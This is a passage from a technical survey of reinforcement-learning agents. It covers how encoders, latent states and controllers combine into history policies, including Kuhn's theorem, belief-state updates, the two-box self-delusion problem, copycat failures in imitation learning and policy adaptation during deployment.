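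*HaM-World* (2026) again separates the encoder from the memory, much as Ha and Schmidhuber did. Its encoder computes $z_t = E(o_t)$ from the current observation alone, and the memory reads the latents and actions. On six simulated control tasks, its average score was 10.3% above that of TD-MPC2, a strong agent that also plans with a learned model. An encoder without memory can therefore still be competitive, as long as another part of the agent keeps the history.

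### A coin that the encoder remembers

A very small example shows what sampling does to the claim of equivalence. Suppose that every observation is identical, for instance a blank screen. At the first step the encoder tosses a fair coin, and it keeps the result as its latent from then on. The controller outputs the latent, so heads gives action 1 at every step and tails gives action 0. Half of all runs are 1, 1, 1, … and the other half are 0, 0, 0, …

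A raw-observation policy can copy the odds at each step by choosing 1 with probability one half. But it chooses independently each time, so two successive actions match only half the time, and ten in a row all match with probability 1/512. If it always chose 1, its actions would all match, but it would never produce the runs of 0s.

Seeing all past observations doesn't help, because they are the same in every run and so contain no information about which action the agent took before. A policy that sees them but not its own actions still has to choose independently at each step, and with even odds it also matches half the time.

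A history policy that sees its own actions can reproduce the behaviour exactly. It chooses at random at the first step and then repeats its previous action. It doesn't store the coin flip in memory, but its first action contains the same information.

The example is extreme because the screen never changes. If a robot chooses at random whether to pass a pillar on the left or the right, its camera soon shows which way it went, so a policy on observations can continue in the same direction without a record of its actions. The record matters when later observations don't show what the agent chose.

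### Kuhn's theorem and perfect recall

In game theory, a player with a mixed strategy randomly picks a complete deterministic plan before the game and follows it throughout, while a player with a behavioural strategy makes a new random choice at each decision. The coin agent follows a mixed strategy with two plans, "always 1" and "always 0", and the history policy that copies it is a behavioural strategy.

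By Kuhn's theorem, the two kinds of strategy can produce the same behaviour if the player has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has seen and done. Sinha and Mahajan apply the theorem to agents in partially observable tasks. A policy that remembers all its observations but not its actions lacks perfect recall, which matters in the coin example.

A Dreamer agent draws random numbers at every step, but we can generate them all before the run and write them in a list, along with any that the controller uses. Once the list is fixed, each latent is a function of the history, by the same substitution as before, so the agent follows one deterministic history policy. Choosing the list at random therefore amounts to choosing that policy at random. If the random numbers are independent of the environment, Kuhn's theorem guarantees that some history policy behaves in the same way.

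This also means that some deterministic history policy earns at least as much expected reward as the sampling agent. The agent's expected reward is an average over the deterministic policies that the possible lists produce, and at least one of those policies must match or exceed the average. PlaNet's failure to learn without sampling is compatible with this, since a good deterministic policy can exist even if training without randomness fails to find it.

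### Averaging over the latent

The equivalent history policy can be written down explicitly. Let $\beta_t(z)$ be the probability that the agent's current latent is $z$, given the history $h_t$. Let $C(a \mid z)$ be the probability that the controller chooses action $a$ when the latent is $z$. The history policy is the average

$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_z \beta_t(z)\, C(a \mid z),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the latent is continuous.

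At the first step, $\beta_1$ is simply the encoder's distribution given $o_1$. The later steps need more care. When the agent takes action $a_t$, an observer who cannot see the latent learns something about it, because some latents make that action more likely than others. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probability of each latent by $C(a_t \mid z)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The encoder then makes its next draw. If $E(z' \mid z, a_t, o_{t+1})$ is the probability that it moves from $z$ to $z'$, the update is

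$$\beta_{t+1}(z') = \sum_z E(z' \mid z, a_t, o_{t+1})\, \frac{\beta_t(z)\, C(a_t \mid z)}{\sum_y \beta_t(y)\, C(a_t \mid y)}.$$

The observation $o_{t+1}$ does not call for a similar correction, because the environment responds to the action and never sees the latent.

In a less extreme version of the coin example, the controller outputs the coin's value 90% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. The table shows how the history policy changes with the actions so far. The last column leaves out the correction for past actions.

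| Actions so far | Probability that the coin is heads | Probability that the next action is 1 | The same without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The controller $C$ appears inside the update, so the average depends on both the encoder and the controller. With the same encoder and a controller that ignores the coin, the actions would carry no information about the coin and $\beta_t$ would stay at one half. An engineer can replace the controller without changing the encoder, but then has to work out the equivalent history policy again.

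The equivalence holds only for histories that the agent can produce by itself, so the two systems can differ once someone else chooses an action. Suppose the coin in the original example shows tails and an engineer overrides the first action, replacing 0 with 1. At the next step, the agent returns to 0 because its coin hasn't changed, but the history policy repeats the 1 in its record.

Recordings cause the same difficulty. If an engineer feeds the observations and actions of an old run into a new copy of the coin agent, the copy tosses its own coin and differs from the recording half the time, even though the copy is working correctly. For a fair comparison, the engineer has to save the random numbers along with the run, or compare the distributions of many complete runs.

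### Latent marginalisation in practice

*Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* applies this kind of averaging to real agents. Its method, SMAC (Stochastic Marginal Actor-Critic), builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that rewards an agent for both doing the task and varying its actions. SAC usually adds independent noise to each part of an action, whereas a random latent allows more structured variation. In a test with four equally good actions, a policy with a random latent learned all four, while an ordinary policy settled on one.

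The variety bonus depends on the entropy of the averaged policy, which measures how random its actions are and is hard to compute. A simple estimate overstated the entropy, reaching values around $10^{18}$, and the agent learned nothing. SMAC draws several latents, picks an action using one of them, and averages the probability of that action over all of them. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true entropy, and it gets closer as the number of latents grows. SMAC also averages its estimates of future reward over several latents.

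On simulated movement tasks with image input, SMAC combined with the recurrent state-space model often needed less experience to find a good policy than a version of SAC that uses only one sampled latent. It ran almost as fast, at 60 frames a second compared with 63. It was also usually better with noisy images. On a reaching task with heavy noise, for example, it scored 925, compared with 782 for the SAC version. On a hopping task with light noise, it scored 731 compared with 571, but the scores there varied by about 400 points, so that gain is much less certain.

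The formula behind the method has the same outer average as the history policy above, but a different update:

$$\beta_{t+1}(z') = \sum_z E(z' \mid z, a_t, o_{t+1})\, \beta_t(z).$$

The encoder takes the past action as an input, but the formula lacks the factor $C(a_t \mid z)$, so it does not use the action as evidence about which latent the agent sampled. In the coin example, the formula gives even odds at every step, as in the last column of the table.

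When SMAC gathers experience, it carries one sampled latent from each step to the next, as Dreamer does, so the formula does not exactly describe how the agent acts. This update would be correct if someone else had chosen the past actions, or if the agent redrew all its latents from the beginning before each action.

The practical effect is probably small, because each new image gives the encoder a lot of information about the scene, so old draws have less influence on the new latent. The paper uses the same symbol for the latent's distribution given the history and its distribution given the previous latent. If SMAC averages only over the newest draw and keeps the previous latent fixed, the correction is unnecessary, because the last action adds no information about a latent that is already known. The reported gains are evidence that averaging helps training, but not that the averaged policy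 matches the agent's behaviour.

### When the latent is enough

Kuhn's theorem concerns policies that see the whole history, while a controller sees only the latent. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which this costs nothing. For a deterministic encoder with $z_t = \sigma_t(h_t)$, the latent is an information state if, for every history and action,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = r(z_t, a_t),$$

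$$P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward and $r$ is some fixed function. Once we know the latent and the action, the rest of the history must not improve our prediction of the reward or of the next latent. If both conditions hold, some fixed, deterministic controller on the latent does as well as the best history policy.

Neither condition is enough alone. A latent that is always zero predicts its own next value perfectly but contains no information about the reward. Kim (2026) similarly argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a world model's latent can predict future observations well and still lose distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

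The standard example of an information state is the belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden state of the world given the history. Kim describes the Dreamer agents as approximating this belief state. *ARROW* calls its combined memory and sample Markovian, meaning the next latent depends only on the current latent and the action. This is true inside the simulated runs because the predictor has no other inputs, but the real environment may depend on information the latent has lost.

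Sampling the latent can discard information about uncertainty. If the history leaves a 70% chance that a block came from the left pad and a 30% chance that it came from the right, a belief state contains both probabilities. A single sample might indicate only "left", just as it might if the chance were 99%. The memory part of the latent can keep these probabilities, but training does not guarantee that it will.

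### Controllers that change with time or choose at random

When the latent is not an information state, the best fixed deterministic controller may be worse than one that changes its rule over time or chooses at random. Suppose that a robot has to unlock a door and then push it, but the latent is the same before and after the door is unlocked. A fixed deterministic controller either turns the key forever or pushes forever, and the door never opens. A controller that chooses to turn the key with probability $p$, and otherwise pushes, needs

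$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$$

steps on average, which is 4 at the best value, $p = 1/2$. A controller that turns the key at step 1 and pushes at step 2 needs only two steps. The clock gives it the information that the latent has lost.

Sinha and Mahajan demonstrate both effects separately. In their row of coloured cells, described in the introduction, a rule that changes with time earns the maximum reward even though its latent is still only the colour. In their simulations, the best fixed random rule does about as well as the best fixed deterministic one, so choosing at random hardly helps there.

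Random choice does help in their other problem, which has three hidden states that all give the same observation. Action 0 gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2, depending on the state, and action 1 always gives −0.5. The agent starts in the state where action 0 gives −1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed controller chooses action 1 about 39% of the time and gets more reward than a controller that always chooses the same action.

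If the controller may change with time, randomness does not raise the best achievable reward. Sinha and Mahajan prove this from the shape of the value function. A simpler argument uses the list of random numbers. If an action is drawn before the run for every combination of time step and latent, the controller follows a deterministic plan that changes with time. The random controller's expected reward is the average over such plans, so at least one plan earns at least that much. A fixed controller cannot follow such a plan, because the plan may give different actions for the same latent at different times.

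Finding the best time-varying controller when the latent forgets requires a different method from ordinary dynamic programming, which normally works backwards from the end of the task and relies on the agent remembering everything it knew at earlier steps. The course notes *Designer’s Approach* solve the problem from the position of a designer who chooses all the rules before the run starts. The designer tracks the joint probabilities of the world's state and the agent's latent, which are predictable from the rules chosen so far, and picks the best rule for each time step. This requires a known model of the environment. For a controller that sees only the current observation, the best rule can keep changing even in a task that never ends.

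These results suggest a test for a trained encoder. If the latent is an information state, giving the controller a clock or letting it choose randomly cannot raise the best reward it can achieve. An improvement from adding the time step, like the one Tsagkas and colleagues measured in their bin-picking task, therefore suggests that the latent may be missing information the controller needs. This isn't proof, because the extra input may also make a good controller easier to learn.

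## Encoders that read the controller's past actions: the prize-or-frog problem

The recurrent encoders in R2D2 and the Dreamer agents take the controller's previous action as an input. If an engineer attaches a different controller to such an encoder, the new controller will choose its actions for different reasons, so the latent may no longer contain the true probabilities for the hidden state of the world, given the history.

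### An expert who knows where the prize is

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem with two boxes to show how this can go wrong. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. Here $\theta$ is the number of the box with the prize, $a$ is the number of the box that someone opens, and $o$ is $+1$ if that box contains the prize and $-1$ if it contains the frog.

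Suppose we train an encoder on recordings of the expert, which contain $a$ and $o$ but not $\theta$. The expert opens box 1 in half of them, and every opened box contains the prize. An encoder that fits these recordings perfectly gives probability 1 to "the prize is in box 1" as soon as it reads that the expert has chosen box 1. This is correct as long as the expert is choosing.

Now the agent chooses instead. It doesn't know $\theta$, so it can best imitate the expert by opening each box half the time. Say it picks box 1. The encoder reads the same action as before and outputs the same latent, so the agent predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The same happens with box 2, so over many runs the agent always predicts a prize but finds a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

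### The action as evidence and as an intervention

Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from. If the action counts as evidence about the prize, then

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ describes how the expert chooses. The agent chooses with some probability $Q(a)$ that cannot depend on $\theta$, because the agent doesn't know $\theta$. With the agent's factor in place of the expert's,

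$$P(\theta=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a=1)) = \frac{Q(1) \cdot \tfrac12}{Q(1) \cdot \tfrac12 + Q(1) \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac12.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, which means that someone sets the value from outside. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. A farmer who sees how long the sprinkler has run learns something about the season. A farmer who sets the running time learns nothing about the season, but can still predict how slippery the pavement will be. In the same way, an agent's own action is informative about its consequences, but not about hidden facts that were already settled when it acted. (It can be evidence about the agent's own sampled latent, as in the coin example, but that is a fact about the agent.)

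Once the box is open, its contents are evidence too. If the action counts as an intervention, the formula becomes

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta).$$

If the action counts as evidence, the right-hand side has one more factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$. Suppose the agent opens box 1 and finds the frog. The formula without this factor correctly implies that the prize is in box 2, but adding the factor gives $0/0$, because the expert never opens a box with a frog in it. The recordings contain no such case, so a trained encoder could output anything.

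Ortega and colleagues also tried both formulas on a task with repeated choices and a less reliable expert. The task has five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent has to find the best arm by imitating this expert.

When the agent counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in only one of three runs. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs.

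Three runs are a small sample, but the arithmetic explains the result. Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The best arm fails 25% of the time and the others 75%, so this failure should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by 3. But if the pull itself also counts as evidence, it multiplies those odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. The odds therefore double, so even a failed pull makes the arm look better.

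By the unrolling argument, the deluded agent is still one policy on the history if its parameters are fixed. But its controller is not replaceable, because the encoder is correct only when the expert chooses the actions.

### Training on the agent's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent act during training while an expert who knows $\theta$ watches. At each step, the agent outputs probabilities for the expert's next action and draws its own action from them. The agent's action goes into its memory and affects what happens next. The expert then reveals the action it would have taken, and the training loss depends on the probability the agent gave that action. The expert's answer is used only to compute the loss and never enters the agent's memory. The agent learns to predict observations in the usual way, from what it sees.

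In the two-box problem, the agent now opens boxes at random during training and finds the prize half the time, so the encoder learns the correct probability, one half. Ortega and colleagues prove that, if the network is flexible enough and training converges, the agent treats all its past actions as interventions when it makes predictions.

This procedure resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an older method in which an expert labels the situations that a learner reaches. But DAgger is meant to make those situations familiar to the learner, and it helps less as the learner gets better at imitating the expert. When the expert knows something the learner can't observe, this causes an error that remains even if the learner predicts the recorded actions perfectly.

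For the same reason, collecting more recordings doesn't help. If the agent acts differently from the recorded expert, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Training also can't switch to another recording that begins with the agent's action, because the hidden facts may differ there. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that later methods address the case where the expert sees a hidden context that stays fixed for the whole run, and extends them to hidden variables that change during the run and that the expert only partly knows.

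The error does not arise if the agent's observations reveal $\theta$. It also does not arise if the expert uses only the history that the encoder receives, because $P(a \mid \theta, h)$ is then the same for every $\theta$ and cancels from Bayes' rule. R2D2 and the Dreamer agents normally meet this second condition, because they train on actions from their own controllers, which receive only the latent.

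Robots that learn from human operators may not meet this condition, because the operator may have a better view than the robot's cameras or a longer memory. In Put Back Block, the operator remembers which pad the block came from. An encoder that keeps only the last four images can lose that information, but it can learn from the recordings that a movement towards the left pad is good evidence that the block started there. In use, the robot may start moving left by chance, and the encoder will treat that movement as the same evidence.

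### An encoder that does not receive the actions

Leaving the actions out of the encoder's input stops the encoder from reading too much into them, but also from tracking any effects that the observations don't show. Suppose a hidden switch starts at 0 and flips whenever the action is 1, and no observation shows its position. An encoder that doesn't receive the actions can only learn how often the switch is at 1. If it trains with a controller that flips the switch on 10% of steps, it learns to output 0.1 as the probability that the switch is at 1 after one step. If an engineer then attaches a controller that flips it on 90% of steps, the encoder still outputs 0.1, but the true probability is 0.9.

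If the controller flips the switch with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the past, the probability that it is at 1 after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{1-(1-2p)^n}{2}.$$

| Steps | Encoder's output, learned at 10% | True probability at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.756 |

After two steps the numbers happen to match, because both controllers flip the switch exactly once with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$. An engineer who checked the encoder only at that step would find nothing wrong.

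An encoder that receives the actions can count the flips. The switch is at 1 after an odd number of flips and at 0 after an even number, whichever controller made them.

An encoder that doesn't see the controller's past actions can still work well with the controller it was trained with. If that controller is deterministic, the encoder could learn to infer every action from the observations. But to do this, the encoder has to learn that controller's rule, so it will infer the wrong actions when paired with a new controller that follows a different rule.

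### Why the controller cancels out

Counting flips is a simple case of a classical result in control theory. Given all observations and actions so far, the belief state, which is the probability distribution over states, does not depend on the policy that chose the actions. Hans Witsenhausen studied this policy independence in 1975, and lecture notes from Caltech state it for a controller that remembers everything it has seen and done.

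Bacon (2014), in *Belief State as an Information State*, gives a short proof. Let $b_t(x)$ be the probability that the world is in state $x$, given the history $h_t$, and let $g(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that the controller chooses $a_t$ after that history. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $x$ once we also know the new action is

$$P(x_t = x \mid h_t, a_t) = \frac{g(a_t \mid h_t)\, b_t(x)}{\sum_y g(a_t \mid h_t)\, b_t(y)} = \frac{b_t(x)}{\sum_y b_t(y)} = b_t(x).$$

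The factor $g(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the same for every state, so it comes out of the sum and cancels. Bacon writes the proof for a deterministic controller, where $g$ is 0 or 1, but the same step works for one that randomises. The world then moves to a new state and the next observation arrives:

$$b_{t+1}(x') = \frac{P(o_{t+1} \mid x') \sum_x P(x' \mid x, a_t)\, b_t(x)}{\sum_{y} P(o_{t+1} \mid y) \sum_x P(y \mid x, a_t)\, b_t(x)}.$$

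This update includes only the behaviour of the world. The controller affects which actions occur, and hence which histories, but not the belief that follows from a given history.

The proof also explains both earlier errors. In the two-box problem, the expert's choice depends on the hidden state as well as the history, so the factor $g(a_t \mid x, h_t)$ stays inside the sum. In the switch example, the encoder's history lacks the actions, so the encoder has to average over them using the probabilities that a particular controller assigns to them.

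Delays in sharing actions can have a similar effect. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011), in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, analysed systems in which several controllers learn each other's observations and actions only after a delay. A belief about the current state based on the shared information depends on the rules the controllers have been using. Nayyar and colleagues show that the belief need depend only on the most recent rules, as long as each controller keeps track of them.

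The exact belief state is independent of the policy, but a trained encoder only approximates it. The controller that flips the switch on 10% of steps makes five flips in a row with probability 0.00001, while the one that flips it on 90% of steps does so with probability 0.59. An encoder trained with the first controller has almost no examples of the histories that the second produces most often. Its inputs contain enough information to compute the correct belief state for those histories, but it may not have learned how to compute it.

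### Imitation policies that copy their own last action

This gap between the exact belief and what a network learns is most visible in imitation learning, where a policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Demonstrated actions usually change slowly, so the previous action predicts the next one well. If a driver waits at a red light for 300 steps and then sets off, the rule "repeat the last action" is right 299 times out of 300, but a car that follows it never sets off.

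Researchers have known about such errors for years. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) credits de Haan and colleagues (2019) with showing that extra information can make an imitation policy worse, because the policy may rely on things that accompany the expert's action without causing it. Wen and colleagues (2020) then described the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees its own history learns to repeat its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

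Lee's own study measured copying in a simulated drone that flies through forests to a series of waypoints. A frozen encoder with no memory turns each camera and depth image into a latent. A predictor uses the last command the drone received to estimate what the latent will be a tenth of a second later. The controller takes both latents, the direction of the goal, the drone's measured motion and the last command, and outputs 16 velocity commands covering 0.32 seconds.

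Lee trained the controller on about 5.5 million frames from an expert planner. On expert flights held out from training, its first command was typically within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's. It then completed none of the 60 missions it flew.

To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame and measured how much the output changed. The correct commands for two frames typically differed by 1.13 metres per second.

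| Input taken from another frame | Typical change in the command (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Last command | 0.85 |
| Measured velocity | 0.31 |
| Image | 0.01 |
| Goal | 0.01 |

The policy made almost no use of either the trees or the destination. On expert flights this adds almost no error, because the last command is within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one. When the drone flies itself, the last command is the policy's own output, so an early error persists.

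Without the last command as input, the controller copied the measured velocity instead and again completed none of 60 missions. Lee then used DAgger, with the expert labelling the states that the policy reached and taking over in dangerous ones. After one round, the policy completed 38 of 180 test missions (21.1%). After a second round, the rate fell to 12.8%, and four further variants completed between 11.1% and 15.6%.

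One of these variants withheld the last command and the velocity from the controller. The controller finally responded to the image and the goal, by about 0.4 metres per second each, but it matched the expert much less closely. The last command still influenced it, because the predictor receives that command and the controller reads the predictor's output. Removing an action from the controller's inputs therefore doesn't remove the action's influence if the latent still contains it.

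Lee trained each variant only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. The expert also had information from the simulator that the drone lacked, as the expert in the two-box problem did, and the study does not separate the effect of that information from the effect of plain copying. But the swap test is direct evidence of what the first policy used, and it is hard to dismiss the contrast between the policy's error of 0.02 metres per second on expert flights and its 60 failed missions. On states that a DAgger-trained policy had flown into, the first policy's error was 0.50 metres per second, about 25 times as large.

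### How common the problem is

Other robot policies have the opposite fault: their actions follow from their previous ones less closely than an expert's do. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict each action from the previous action alone, once on expert demonstrations and once on a policy's own runs. They divided the error on the demonstrations by the error on the policy's runs. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict this way than the expert's, which is a sign of copying. Policies trained to output a single best action had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, had ratios between 0.01 and 0.1.

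Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to output their past actions as well as their future ones. On four tasks with physical robots that require memory, these policies succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies without a history averaged 15%, and policies with a history but without the extra training scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. Lee's controller turns noise into actions, as diffusion policies do, but it copied heavily, so this type of controller does not always prevent copying. Lee's controller receives the last command as a separate input, which may make that command easier to copy.

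A latent can also be correct on the expert's runs and wrong on the agent's own without any obvious copying. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which requires tracking how many buttons it has pressed. They tested whether a classifier could read this number from the policy's internal features, then added a loss that trained the visual encoder to predict it. This improved accuracy on new expert runs, but on the policy's own runs accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can produce. Their method, which keeps only a few key images from the past, averaged 53.6% on four physical tasks, compared with 12.8% for a policy given an ordinary long history.

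Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about long histories. For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, they trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that long histories often work well with enough demonstrations and a suitable network. In one task, the robot scoops marshmallows twice and then signals that it has finished. Sobol Mark and colleagues had reported 25% success on this task with an ordinary long history. Agarwal and colleagues reached a high success rate on their own version with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 steps.

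When their long-history policies failed, it was usually because they handled the object poorly. Those that moved the block to the centre and back mostly returned it to the right place. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody has yet rigorously tested whether the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described occurs in diffusion policies. However, one of their results resembles Lee's. With few demonstrations of one assembly task, longer histories lowered the prediction error on unseen expert data but also lowered the success rate.

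### Whether to supply the actions

These results make it hard to decide whether to give an encoder the past actions, because it may need them and still misuse them. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) describes a robot that must lower an apple onto a scale and later move it to a basket. The two moments look almost identical but require opposite movements, so the system gives the policy its past actions.

Guo and colleagues found a case where leaving an action out is clearly better. They add a small correction module to a large robot model that stays fixed. A human operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the action $a_b$ that the large model had proposed. Suppose the module's output is $\Delta$ and one of its inputs is $a_b$. The robot executes $f = a_b + \Delta$, and the training error is

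$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = f - a_h.$$

This equals the error of a new policy $f$ that learns to copy the operator directly. A module that reads the large model's proposal $a_b$ can subtract it, which removes the large model's contribution. The module then has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. Without $a_b$ as an input, it can't cancel the proposal in this way. With the module, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data, but this compares the whole method with the uncorrected model and doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out $a_b$.

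A compromise is to make the past actions less exact. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a robot policy receives about one second of past actions. In training, these come from the demonstrations, with a little random noise added. In use, they are the actions the robot executed. The noise makes exact copying less rewarding and prepares the policy for small deviations. It would not help in the two-box problem, because a slightly noisy record of the expert's choice still shows where the prize is.

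## Encoders that keep learning in use: Policy Adaptation during Deployment

The encoders described so far stop learning when training ends. If an encoder keeps learning during deployment, the same observation can produce different latents at different times, even if the encoder has no recurrent state. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) presented an early and well-documented method of this kind, Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*.

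A robot trained in simulation meets different colours, lighting and friction in the real world, where it usually receives no reward to learn from. PAD therefore uses self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data themselves.

### One gradient step per time step

A PAD agent has an encoder, a controller and a prediction head, which exists only to train the encoder. In movement tasks, the head uses the latents of two successive observations to estimate the action the agent took between them, which is an inverse-dynamics problem. Before deployment, the encoder learns from both the reward and the head's prediction error. During deployment, the controller stays frozen, while the encoder and head continue to learn from the prediction error alone.

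Let $\theta$ be the encoder's parameters, $\phi$ the head's parameters and $P_\phi$ the head. When observation $o_t$ arrives, the loss is

$$L_t(\theta, \phi) = \lVert a_{t-1} - P_\phi(E_\theta(o_{t-1}), E_\theta(o_t)) \rVert^2.$$

The agent takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ and then acts:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla_\theta L_t(\theta_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1}),$$

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta \nabla_\phi L_t(\theta_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1}),$$

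$$a_t = C(E_{\theta_t}(o_t)).$$

Write $U$ for the two updates together and $M_t$ for the pair $(\theta_t, \phi_t)$. Substituting each update into the next, as we did for recurrent encoders, gives

$$M_3 = U(U(M_1, o_1, a_1, o_2), o_2, a_2, o_3).$$

The encoder at step 3 thus depends on all three observations and both actions. At every later step, the encoder likewise depends on all observations and actions so far, so each action depends on every earlier frame of the episode, although the controller receives only the current latent. The current observation first changes the encoder, and the changed encoder then converts that observation into a latent. Each new episode starts again from the trained parameters.

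Each gradient step uses 32 randomly cropped copies of the latest observations, while the controller acts on a version cropped at the centre. Hansen and colleagues chose to predict actions rather than the next latent because an encoder could make the next latent perfectly predictable by always outputting zeros.

### The controller supplies the labels

The inverse-dynamics loss uses the agent's own actions as labels. These labels are correct whichever controller is acting, because the action helped cause the change between the two observations. In the prize-or-frog problem, the encoder instead used the action as evidence about a hidden fact that the agent did not know. Even with correct labels, the controller in PAD still affects what the encoder learns and how fast.

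For example, suppose a robot moves along a line and its camera reports its position $x$. The encoder multiplies the report by $\theta$, which is 1 after training, and the head takes the change in the latent as its estimate of the action. Someone then fits a lens that doubles the reported position, so $\theta$ should now be 1/2. When the robot moves by $a$, the loss is

$$(a - 2\theta a)^2 = a^2(1 - 2\theta)^2.$$

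If the head stays fixed, each gradient step multiplies the distance between $\theta$ and 1/2 by $1 - 8\eta a^2$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a controller that moves 1 unit at a time, this factor is 0.6, and $\theta$ falls to about 0.54 in five steps. With a controller that moves 0.1 units at a time, the factor is 0.996 and $\theta$ is still 0.99 after five steps, and if the robot stands still, the encoder does not change at all.

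Two controllers can therefore start with the same encoder and the same lens and end up with different encoders. An engineer who replaces the controller changes both the latents and how the agent responds to them, so the parts are even less replaceable than in an agent with fixed parameters.

### What Hansen and colleagues measured

Hansen and colleagues compared each agent with and without adaptation in 36 altered environments, and adaptation improved results in 31 of them. The changes included random colours, video backgrounds, distracting objects and different physics. The table shows some of the results, with average scores for the simulated tasks and success rates for a real robot arm.

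| Test | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, random colours | 406 | 468 |
| Ball in cup, random colours | 471 | 563 |
| Walker walk, random colours, episodes ten times as long | 3,830 | 5,505 |
| Cartpole balance, random colours, episodes ten times as long | 7,746 | 7,670 |
| Real arm, pushing a cube on a patterned cloth | 64% | 88% |
| Real arm, pushing a cube under disco lights | 72% | 84% |

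The count of 31 includes some very small gains, such as one from 355 to 362 in a task where scores varied by about 100 between training runs. In one of the five exceptions, the robot already succeeded every time, and in the other four the results fell by less than 3%. Training on many random colours in advance is a simpler remedy, and it beat PAD on Walker walk with a score of 594, but PAD did better on six of the nine colour tasks.

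The long episodes are the best test of whether continued learning eventually spoils the encoder. Adaptation helped in six of the seven tasks, and on Walker walk its advantage grew from 15% in normal episodes to 44% in long ones. On the seventh task, Cartpole balance, it did about 1% worse, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. But the long episodes are still short compared with the weeks or months a robot might be in use.

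In another test, the researchers discarded each update after a single step, so the encoder could adapt only to the latest pair of observations. The version that kept its updates scored higher on seven of the nine colour tasks, which is evidence that older frames influence the behaviour, as the equations imply.

On the real arm, each observation was a single image, so without adaptation the encoder and controller together were exactly a policy on single images. With adaptation, they were no longer equivalent to such a policy. Adaptation also raised the number of successful pushes on the cloth from 16 to 22 out of 25.

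### A latent that turns by 90 degrees

A frozen controller can work only if the latent keeps its meaning, and the prediction loss does not guarantee this. Suppose a robot arm's latent is two numbers, how far the target is to the right and how far it is ahead. At each step the controller moves the arm right and ahead by a tenth of these distances. The head recovers this movement from the change in the latent.

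Now suppose the encoder's updates rotate the latent by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. A retrained head can undo this rotation and predict every action as accurately as before, so the loss does not show the change. The controller has not changed and still uses the first number as the distance to the right. A target 10 centimetres to the right used to have the latent $(10, 0)$ and now has $(0, 10)$, so the arm moves forward instead of right. As it repeats the error, the arm circles the target and slowly moves away from it.

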